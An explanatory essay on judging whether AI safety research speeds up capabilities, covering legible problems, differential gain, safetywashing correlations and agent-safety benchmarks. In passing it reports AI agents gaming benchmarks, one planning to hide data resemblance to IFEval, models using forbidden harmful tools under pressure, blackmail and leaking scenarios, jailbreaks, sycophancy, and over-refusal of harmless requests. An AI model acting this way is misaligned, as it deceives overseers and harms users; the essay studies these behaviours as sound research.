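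Companies can also come to want a method because the law requires it. Critch thought the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety was to work on demands that governments were likely to make in the next 10 to 30 years. A company can easily claim that a proposed rule is impossible to meet when the necessary algorithms are ten years away, but that claim is much weaker once researchers have published them. By this reasoning, a method for limiting power-seeking could be worth developing even if no company would adopt it voluntarily, as long as a government might one day require it.

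### Problems that leaders can already see

A safety result could also do harm by removing a company's reason to delay deployment. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2025), calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy an AI system, or allow others to, until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure to them, hard for them to understand, or in a common blind spot, so they may well go ahead without a solution.

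Suppose that leaders will deploy once a legible problem is solved, which will take four years, and that an illegible problem will take six. When they deploy, the illegible problem is still two years from a solution. If more researchers join the legible problem and solve it in three years, leaders deploy a year sooner, when the illegible problem is three years from a solution. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. He would rather people worked on illegible problems, above all by making them legible, which he considers almost as good as solving them.

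His examples of legible problems include models that help terrorists build bioweapons and models that say they want to cause human extinction. His list of neglected problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* includes the possibility that advanced AI will favour attackers over defenders, and the risk of serious mistakes if AI systems help with safety research without being good at philosophy. A commenter on that post says that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition work on legible problems, but allows for exceptions.

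Critch had made part of this argument in 2020, when he wrote that progress in alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems and leaves society less time to agree on treaties. Wei Dai's version is more general and provoked a long discussion.

Many commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If the leaders in the example were going to deploy after three years regardless, solving the legible problem by then would make the system safer without bringing deployment forward. When a commenter made a similar point about rushed releases, Wei Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems are likely to delay deployment. This reply is sound, but it makes the claim much narrower, because a problem can be obvious to a company's leaders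 without delaying anything. Another commenter gave the example of a model spec, the document that sets out how a company's model should behave. A poor spec would be very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down, so improving it should reduce risk without making dangerous AI arrive any sooner.

The same commenter argued that the best time to work on a problem is often once it has become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in experiments and test solutions. Wei Dai had compared problems that are equally easy to make progress on, but in practice the legible ones tend to be easier. The commenter admitted that they also tend to attract more people. Some illegible problems may be out of reach until researchers have solved a legible one, which is how Wei Dai summarises Christiano's defence of RLHF.

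John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make things better because others will respond badly. He worried more that researchers were solving legible problems in ways that made the illegible ones worse. Wei Dai answered that people could defend capabilities research the same way, since a more capable AI is also good if everyone else handles it responsibly. Wentworth thought capabilities research was different because it directly involves building something dangerous. His distinction is reasonable for someone training a larger model, but less so for a theoretical advance that others would have to turn into a system.

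### Where the screen goes wrong

The screen rejects too much when used as a test for harm. Companies want almost anything that fixes a fault in their products, including fixes that add nothing to general capabilities. A team that trained a model to admit uncertainty would fail the screen, even though the model would be no better at research or planning. The screen also misses some harmful work, because companies don't always know what they will want. A theoretical insight into how networks process information may interest no company when it appears but help somebody design a better network two years later.

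The need question leads researchers away from problems that companies want to solve but work on too little, too late or only in private. It can also lead them towards topics that others had good reason to leave alone. One of Wei Dai's commenters suspected that any list of neglected alignment problems would include many of these. Woodside's first condition should screen out such topics, but only if researchers are realistic about whether the work will succeed and who would use it.

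A funder can fairly easily correct mistakes about whether research needs its support, because publications and companies' spending give some indication of who is already doing the work. Mistakes about whether the research would cause harm are harder to notice. If researchers avoid working on honesty or robustness because companies would like the results, nobody finds out what the abandoned projects would have achieved.

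## Measuring whether a method improves safety without improving general performance

Once a team has a working method, it can measure the method's effects by testing a model with and without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much the method improves the team's safety goal and how much it changes a measure that tracks general capabilities, such as image recognition accuracy or Atari scores.

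In full, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a base model and keep one copy unchanged.
2. Apply the safety method to another copy, with everything else the same.
3. Score both copies on a safety metric and on several general ones.
4. Work out how much the safety score would usually have changed given the change in general performance, and subtract that from the actual change.

The last step needs a trendline, which is the usual relation, across models, between general performance and a safety score. Researchers plot a number of ordinary models and draw the straight line that fits them best. The slope is the number of points by which the safety score usually rises when general performance rises by one point. Then:

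**differential gain = change in safety − slope × change in general performance**

A positive result means the method made the model safer than its general performance would predict. A result of zero means the method only moved the model along the trendline. Any other way of making the model that much more capable would probably have raised the safety score by about as much.

Image recognition researchers use a very similar measure called effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on unfamiliar photos minus the accuracy that the trendline predicts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) fits the line to standard models only. It excludes models designed to be robust or trained on extra data, because including them would shift the line they are measured against. The paper also stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so that a gain from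 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. Plain percentage points are good enough for small changes.

### Anomaly detection on ImageNet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, which is detecting inputs unlike anything the model was built to handle. The general metric is accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The safety metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.

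An anomaly detector scores how unusual each photo looks and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the user picks. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal photos wrongly flagged at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random anomaly as more unusual than a random normal photo. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

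In their 2022 plot, ordinary models with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at detecting anomalies, so a team could raise its AUROC just by building a better classifier. But if the trendline is extended to 100% accuracy, it reaches an AUROC of only about 88%, which means even a perfect classifier would get about one comparison in eight wrong. To do better than that, researchers need methods that detect anomalies better at the same classification accuracy, and the plot shows that this is possible.

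The 88% is an extrapolation, and the relation might change before that point. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) also supports the relation, finding that classifiers that are better at sorting familiar categories are also better at recognising images that belong to none of them. AUROC doesn't measure whether a system names familiar objects correctly, and *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) discourages using it to judge systems that must both name familiar objects and recognise unfamiliar ones.

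### A worked example

The three methods below are invented. The slope is 0.5, so the safety score usually rises by half a point for each one-point gain in general performance.

| Invented method | Safety | General performance | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on monitor | +4 | 0 | 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 4 |
| More training data | +4 | +8 | 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0 |
| Extra caution | +3 | −2 | 3 − 0.5 × (−2) = 4 |

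The monitor and the extra data raise the safety score equally, but the extra data's safety gain is no larger than any other eight-point improvement in general performance would have produced. Extra caution raises the safety score less than the monitor does, but it also lowers general performance by two points, which would usually lower the safety score by one point. After adjusting for that expected loss, extra caution ties with the monitor.

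The cautious version has an alignment tax of two points, so companies may not use it. The monitor is therefore probably the better result, even though the formula gives both the same score.

The slope, which describes how two scores usually move together, is also different from X, the amount of safety progress that Christiano would demand for each unit of acceleration. X is a judgement about harm, so somebody who worries a lot about acceleration could reject a method that scored +10 on safety and +8 on general performance, even though its differential gain would be 6. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that more cautious researchers also check whether general performance has stayed roughly the same.

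### Recent results

Many safety papers now report both kinds of score, though they rarely compare them with a trendline. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives enough figures to attempt that comparison. The paper covers sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In one method, the model answers a plain question and then learns to give the same answer when the user suggests a wrong one. The safety metric was how often a model resisted wrong suggestions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the general metric was accuracy on the ordinary version of MMLU.

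A line fitted to their five models before this training has a slope of about 1.1, which gives these differential gains:

| Model | Resists wrong suggestions (%) | MMLU (%) | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 → 61.7 | 61.0 → 61.6 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0 | 76.9 → 78.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 65.9 → 66.0 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 81.4 → 82.3 | 10.7 |
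| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 90.3 → 89.1 | 4.5 |

Five models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and the two scores are bound to be related because they come from the same questions. But the method clearly improved safety by more than the line predicts. Even for Gemma 2 27B, which gained the most on MMLU, the slope would have to be above 5 for the MMLU gain to account for the whole safety gain.

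The same experiments show that a model can have a high differential gain even though it has become less safe. For comparison, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker model. It became more sycophantic, resisting wrong suggestions 81.4% of the time instead of 86.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. Its differential gain is about 21, far higher than any in the table, because the trendline predicts that a model with such a low MMLU score would be even more sycophantic. A positive differential gain therefore means little unless the safety score has gone up, so a team should always report the changes in the safety and MMLU scores separately too.

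In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report a large safety gain with a modest drop in general performance. They trained language models from scratch and gave some of them extra documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. All the models then went through the same later training. They were tested on questions with one aligned and one misaligned option, with a prompt encouraging good behaviour. The model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. It averaged 45% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49% for the other model.

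Tice and colleagues provide no trendline, but the conclusion hardly depends on one. A trendline could explain away the 25-point safety gain, which came with a 4-point loss in general performance, only if models usually became more than six points less safe for each point of general performance they gained. The loss in general performance is less certain than the safety gain, because they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to see how much the general scores vary by chance.

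In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. For every problem, the agents' best method improved on the base model's score on a safety benchmark the agents had never seen. Each method also had to pass a check on MMLU, school maths problems, and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. A method failed only if the range of likely values for its score on one of these tests lay entirely below the base model's range.

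This check can detect an alignment tax but not a capabilities externality, since a method that raised all three scores by ten points would pass. It also misses fairly large losses. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They still passed because the test used only 200 IFEval prompts, too few to confirm a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Small externalities are hard to detect. If two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, score near 50% and differ by two points, each would have to answer about 9,600 questions before their 95% confidence intervals stopped overlapping. Comparing the copies question by question would reduce that number, but a team that tests a few hundred questions and finds "no significant change" has little evidence that the method left general performance unchanged.

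A general benchmark can also be gamed. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods. In ten cases, an agent wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and one of these agents planned to hide how closely its data resembled IFEval. None of the ten methods ranked near the top, but a human team under pressure to show that its method is harmless would be similarly tempted.

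### What to compare the method with

Whether a method appears to improve general performance can also depend on which model it is compared with. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) found that standard safety training improves several safety scores but often lowers some general ones, and it proposes a training method that preserves more of the general performance. Such a method might look capabilities-neutral compared with the original model. But a company would probably have released the model with standard safety training, and the new method produces a more capable model than that one. The second comparison matters more to anyone worried about speeding up AI.

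*Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a method that blocks, on average, more than 98% of jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests), while scores for maths, coding and general knowledge stay the same or improve. Someone screening for capabilities externalities would need to explain any improvement in those scores, though most readers would see it as a bonus.

### Choosing the general tests

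*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of general metric can change which models look more robust. It compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos, to see which do better on a new set of photos than their general performance would predict. The YFCC models mostly looked more robust when the general metric was ImageNet accuracy, while the ImageNet models did when it was accuracy on YFCC photos. Models tend to do badly on a general test that doesn't match their training data, so their predicted score on the new photos is low and they appear to beat it.

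Shi and colleagues addressed this by using both general scores together. In the notation above, this means subtracting the change in each general metric multiplied by its own slope. For models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, the average advantage then shrank from about six points to zero.

Safety researchers could make the same mistake with chatbots if they relied on a single knowledge test. A method that made a model much better at planning but taught it no new facts would leave its score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions unchanged and look like pure safety progress. Such a test would also miss some losses, such as a model answering fewer harmless requests. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the model answered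 also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%.

### What before-and-after testing misses

A team with only a theoretical insight has nothing to test, though other people may later build on the insight. When a team does have a method, the test covers only the models the team tried, which are often small because small models are cheap to train.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that RLHF lowered the general scores of small models. Models with 13 billion or 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did better after RLHF on questions asked without worked examples. A team that tested only small models would have recorded an alignment tax and missed the capabilities externality in larger ones. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) found that a prompt meant to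 make models helpful, honest and harmless likewise made small models noticeably worse at coding and the two larger ones better.

The benefit of a technical idea can also grow with scale when the idea already helps at small scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. But most of the other improvements they tested gave about the same benefit at every size. So small experiments are still informative, especially if a team tries several sizes and checks whether the effect on general performance grows with size.

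Elicitation gains are easy to miss for a different reason. A benchmark's prompts may already bring out the ability being tested. Bai and colleagues' larger models improved after RLHF when they had to answer without examples, but did about the same as before when the prompt included a few. The examples probably showed the model what to do even without RLHF. A team that ran only the version with examples would have called RLHF capabilities-neutral, even though most users don't supply examples and would have found the model more capable.

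## Checking whether a safety benchmark mostly measures capability

The before-and-after test is only as good as its safety metric. If the metric mostly measures capability, a company can raise the score by training a bigger model and then announce that the model is safer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for presenting gains in general capabilities as progress on safety. They describe three ways this happens: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers applying for safety grants present their work as safety research.

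Their remedy is to check whether the benchmark ranks existing models in much the same order as ordinary tests of ability do. Hendrycks came up with the idea for the study.

### From a table of scores to one correlation

Ren and colleagues began with a table of scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks. The models were all open-weight (anyone could download them) and ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered subjects such as common sense, science, medicine, logic and maths, mostly through short questions. Because the benchmarks use different scales, the team standardised each column so that a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model.

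They then reduced each model's 12 scores to one. Picture every model as a point in a space with 12 axes, one per benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's capabilities score is its position along that direction, which is a weighted sum:

**capabilities score = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on benchmark 12)**

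The analysis determines the weights. If they were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The best model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, scored 4.85, and the worst, a very small Qwen model, scored −7.56.

This one direction accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the rest, so summarizing a model's scores as a single number loses fairly little information. The remaining 29% comes mostly from models being unusually good or bad at particular subjects.

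To compare the capabilities score with a safety benchmark, Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at the order of the models. For n models:

**rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))**

Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capabilities, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on a safety benchmark. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical orders give 100%, reversed orders give −100%, and unrelated orders give something near zero. The team calculated this figure, the benchmark's capabilities correlation, after reversing the scores on any benchmark where a high score is bad, so that higher always means safer.

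Scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%, which gives a sense of what counts as high. Pairs of the 12 capability benchmarks correlate at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark in that range is about as close to them as they are to one another. Ren and colleagues called anything under 40% low. They also correlated the safety scores with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the models, and the high correlations hardly changed.

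### What they found in 2024

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions in multiple-choice questions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation, as rated by a language model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
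| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG attack | Resists jailbreak text that an algorithm has optimised | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly track general capabilities. A developer could improve its scores on the top four benchmarks in the table just by training a larger model on more data.

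GPQA is a science exam, but it was on the list because its creators hoped it would help with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisors don't fully understand. An experiment could use its questions to test whether a non-expert can get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do. But a model's own score on the exam measures only its ability in science. *Safetywashing* argues that much work on scalable oversight had become ordinary research on improving maths and question answering.

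Benchmarks that correlate negatively with capabilities are harder to use for safetywashing, because scaling up makes the score worse. The negative correlation for biosecurity is also almost built into the test, which asks about hazardous biology and counts wrong answers as safe. A team could improve that score by making a model worse at everything, so a benchmark with a strongly negative correlation needs a check on general performance as much as one with a strongly positive correlation does.

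Twenty-six models are too few to justify the decimal places in these correlations. A rough 95% interval for MT-Bench runs from 57% to 90%, so its correlation is high at either end. For the GCG attack, the interval runs from about −61% to 13%, so more capable models may resist the attack less well or about equally well. Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, but eight of the 26 were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

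A rank correlation also does not measure how much the score changes. If 26 models scored between 61 and 63 in perfect order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but no company could present a two-point gain as much of an improvement. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark most open to safetywashing when the correlation is high and the trendline is steep.

### Two ways to measure calibration

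Researchers have two common ways of measuring a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration looks like a capability under one measure but not the other.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is calculated after grouping answers by confidence. It is the square root of the average squared gap between the confidence in each group and the share of answers that were right. Lower is better for both.

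The two are closely related. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Each right answer adds (1 − c)² to the Brier score and each wrong one adds c², so the average for the group is a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c². This rearranges to:

**Brier score = (a − c)² + a(1 − a)**

The first part, averaged over all the groups, is the squared RMS calibration error. The second part, which statisticians call refinement, doesn't contain c, so it doesn't depend on whether the model's confidence was appropriate. It shrinks as the model gets more accurate and a approaches 1.

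A weak model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that is always 99% confident but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a much better Brier score of 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.098.

Real models show the same pattern. When Ren and colleagues tested chat models on MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, which they used here in place of the capabilities score, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. A company that reported Brier scores for two generations of its models could truthfully say that "calibration" had improved even if the new model was just as overconfident as the old one.

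TruthfulQA shows a similar effect when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The capabilities correlation is 32.8% when any true answer gets credit and 72.9% when the answer must also be informative. A model can always avoid saying anything false by declining to comment, which takes little ability.

### Whether people could have guessed the results

*Safetywashing* also argues that researchers should choose what to work on by measurement alone, because verbal arguments are a poor guide. For most of the research areas it covers, it presents what it calls dubious intuitive arguments on both sides, then shows that the data don't consistently support either side. On robustness, one argument is that being hard to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent, so making a model hard to fool shouldn't make it more capable. The other is that unreliability keeps self-driving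 cars off the road, so robustness is a capability. Both sound sensible, but the measured correlations with capability depended on the test. They were as high as 81.5% for older robustness tests built from altered or hand-picked sentences, and between −28% and −43% for three kinds of jailbreak. The paper's conclusion casts doubt on any list of research areas that people drew up by argument alone.

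The evidence doesn't fully support this claim. Nobody wrote down predictions before the results came in, and Hendrycks wrote the arguments for both sides. Many of the arguments aren't about correlation at all. "Values are relative", for example, is a reason to doubt that machine ethics is worth doing, but it has no bearing on which models will score well on ETHICS. The paper also makes a successful verbal prediction. It skips the arguments about weapons knowledge on the grounds that the correlation will obviously be negative, and the three correlations are between −81% and −88%.

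The paper then draws another distinction, between what a model knows and what it tends to do, which fits its data fairly well. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right and correlates strongly with capabilities, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave and correlate negatively. The paper cautions against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, which is reasonable with so few examples, but later benchmarks can test it.

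The results do support the narrower claim that the name of a research area is not enough to tell whether a benchmark mostly measures capability. For example, Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic. But among the five models that Irpan and colleagues tested before any consistency training, those with higher MMLU scores were generally better at resisting a user's wrong suggestions, with a rank correlation of 90%. Five models is a small sample, but there is also a plausible reason for the difference. Irpan and colleagues used factual questions, and a wrong suggestion is less likely to sway a model that can answer correctly on its own.

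### Newer models and benchmarks

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier, and its tests mostly involve answering questions. Several later papers cover agents, which carry out tasks with software tools.

Wang, Han and colleagues reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026). One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what an agent did and decide which are unsafe. Among the first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe correlated at 0.85 with its MMLU score (85% on the scale used above). The correlation fell to 0.16 across 20 models.

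An apparent conflict between two safety benchmarks also disappeared when more models were tested. Models that were good at clearing harmless records seemed to do badly on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. A capabilities correlation based on a handful of models may therefore be due to chance.

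With 20 models, R-Judge's official score still had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. That score, called F1, rewards a model for catching unsafe records without raising too many false alarms. So whether the benchmark looks like a capability test depends on how one scores it, much as it does for calibration. A separate problem with F1 here is that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe.

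AgentHarm has the opposite flaw of potentially favoring weaker models, because it counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tried and failed. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models listed, got the best safety score, and we can't tell from the score alone whether it refused the tasks or was just incapable of completing them.

The choice of models matters as well as the number. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models on advice to people whose options are narrowed by war, statelessness or restrictive laws. The rank correlation between a model's overall score and the safety of its advice works out at 0.87 across all 15 models, but only 0.15 among the best eight. The weakest models did badly on everything, which is enough to produce a high correlation across the full set. A developer choosing between two leading models would learn little from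 the high correlation.

#### Testing what a model would do

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) designed *PropensityBench* to measure what models are inclined to do separately from what they are able to do. Each of its 5,874 test cases gives an agent a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one that the instructions explicitly forbid as harmful. The forbidden tool is easier to use, so choosing it takes no special skill. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it didn't cause the error. The agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as warnings that a deadline is near or that the company is losing money.

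Before any pressure, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of cases on average. By the end of the pressure messages, the average was 46.9%, with individual models ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models correctly answered "no" more than 99% of the time. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name, with the warnings unchanged, raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%.

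Safety on this benchmark had a correlation of about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability and safe behaviour are largely decoupled. But with 12 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is −0.50 to 0.64, so their data are compatible with a fairly strong relation in either direction. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence for their conclusion, since both were among the strongest models of their time but their safety results were near opposite extremes.

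These results fit the rule about knowledge and behaviour, but those from another agent benchmark don't. In *LPS-BENCH*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on long tasks, some with vague instructions from a well-meaning user and some with a user trying to trick the agent. Agents that were better at following instructions were generally safer too. Some of this correlation is built into the benchmark, because inefficient planning is one of its nine risks and planning is on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of general capabilities. The tests with a malicious user are a more serious exception to the rule.

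#### How the low correlations should be read

A useless benchmark can also have a low correlation with capabilities, as Ren and colleagues point out. One that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found many other flaws. They judged that 81% test only for risks that researchers already know about, with prompts fixed in advance, and that 79% rely mainly on pass rates, which count a trivial failure the same as a disastrous one. They also stress that nobody knows how most scores relate to harm outside the test, so halving a toxicity score, for instance, may not halve the harm that users suffer.

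Yu and colleagues calculated no capabilities correlations, so their review doesn't show whether the proportion of safety benchmarks that mostly track capability has changed since 2024. There is slight evidence that researchers have accepted part of what *Safetywashing* concluded that year. *Safetywashing* had examined GPQA as a scalable oversight benchmark and LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark. Wang and colleagues use GPQA to measure capability, and Sehwag and colleagues use LMArena for the same purpose.

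### Objections to using the correlation as a screen

A capabilities correlation compares finished models, but someone screening a project needs to know what a particular method will do. Models with high MMLU scores did better on Irpan and colleagues' sycophancy test, yet consistency training improved the results without changing MMLU much. A team could also work on a benchmark with no capabilities correlation and find a training method that makes models better at planning. So a high correlation is a reason to distrust a safety claim based on comparing two different models, but it is very weak evidence that a project has a capabilities externality.

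The correlation might also arise because developers that can afford to train large models can usually afford more safety training. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on 27 base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. The correlation was 69.7% for TruthfulQA, 80.4% for GPQA and −65.6% for sycophancy, and differences in later safety training can't explain these results.

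Differences in safety training could explain more of the results for agents. On the *LPS-BENCH* tests with a malicious user, GPT-5 behaved safely 31% of the time and its successor GPT-5.1 82%. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved safely 9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 66%. General ability probably didn't rise enough between versions to account for such large jumps, and Chen and colleagues give safety tuning as one likely reason the stronger models did better. Wang and colleagues found similarly large gaps between developers. In fictional scenarios that gave a model a motive for blackmail or for leaking secrets, three models with similar scores on MMLU and GPQA had safety scores of 0.99 (o3-mini), 0.70 (Grok 4.3) and 0.19 (DeepSeek-V3). When training makes this much difference, the correlation between capability and safety scores depends heavily on which companies' models are in the sample.

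The vision results in *Safetywashing* have a related weakness. The paper contrasts two tests of image classifiers, one using naturally confusing photos (a correlation of 97.9%) and one using images that an algorithm has altered to fool the model (−41.8%). But the first figure comes from standard models, while the second comes from models that had mostly been adversarially trained at various strengths, including 15 versions of a single network. Stronger adversarial training tends to make a classifier harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures, so the negative correlation may be due more to that group of models than to the test.

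When a safety property really does correlate with capability, Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should leave it alone, because scaling will probably improve it anyway, and work on problems that will persist. This advice resembles the need question and has the same weakness. A rank correlation can show that more capable models are safer even if none of them is safe enough. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest average safety rate in *LPS-BENCH*, but when a user's request left out important details, it avoided acting on a risky guess only 6% of the time.

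The most important practical objection is that a benchmark that correlates with capability can still be a fair test if researchers hold the model fixed. Adjusting a model's confidence doesn't change which answers it gives, so any improvement in its Brier score mostly reflects better calibration. Ren and colleagues accept this but reply that the norm of holding the model fixed doesn't last. Once a benchmark becomes popular, people face pressure to improve the score by any means, and making the model more capable is often the easiest.

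"Safetywashing" gives two examples of safety research using metrics that track general capability. Early research on whether image classifiers can cope with blur and noise used metrics that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work increasingly used metrics that didn't. The main questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, are ambiguous, and its creators added unambiguous ones only for comparison. The capabilities correlation is −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the unambiguous ones. Google DeepMind still reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

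Two examples don't establish a general rule, and the paper mentions one field, the detection of unfamiliar inputs, where researchers commonly hold the model fixed. It recommends designing benchmarks whose scoring automatically removes the effect of capability, as RMS calibration error does. Such benchmarks would protect the public from misleading launch announcements in which a company compares its new model with its old one and holds nothing fixed. A funder deciding on a single project needs them less, because the funder can make the grant conditional on a before-and-after comparison on the same model.

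## Preferring research areas thought to leave capabilities alone

A team can't measure a capabilities externality until it has a working method, and by then it has done most of the research. It is quicker to judge a whole research area once and apply that judgment to every project in it. If years of work on backdoor detection have never made models better at anything else, a funder can reasonably guess that the next backdoor-detection project won't either. This also leaves less room for motivated reasoning, because applicants don't score their own projects.

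Hendrycks and Woodside made such judgments in their 2022 survey. For most areas, they asked separately how far progress in general capabilities would help with the safety problem and how far progress on the safety problem would improve general capabilities. Only the second effect is an externality, though people often confuse the two.

### The 2022 verdicts

Anomaly detection passed because most researchers in the area leave the model unchanged and look for better ways to score how unusual an input is. Some do alter the model's internal representations, but Hendrycks and Woodside thought those changes were of little use outside anomaly detection.

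They also included adversarial robustness among the areas thought to leave capabilities alone. For images, nearly all the methods failed to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, and adversarial training lowered it a lot. For text, automated attacks made little difference to general capabilities, but they warned that examples written by people to fool a text model did seem to improve those capabilities. They included backdoor detection because the work is so specialised, and power-averseness because it takes options away from a model.

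They opposed teaching models people's task preferences, such as which of two summaries someone likes better, because people prefer smarter models. A reader who picks the better summary is partly rewarding accuracy and good writing, so a model trained on thousands of these choices gets better at summarising, whatever else it learns. Companies had already spent years collecting similar comparisons to improve translation, search and advertising.

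Hendrycks and Woodside instead recommended machine ethics, the study of how to get models to act ethically. Researchers would teach a model about wellbeing, impartiality and other things that moral theories treat as important, which would teach it much less about how to do ordinary tasks. They also thought this material would stay relevant even if AI changed the world radically, while a preference about book summaries might not. Because some moral theories judge actions by their consequences, they warned that researchers might be tempted to make models better at predicting consequences, and prediction is a general capability. They advised researchers to use the predictive ability that models already had.

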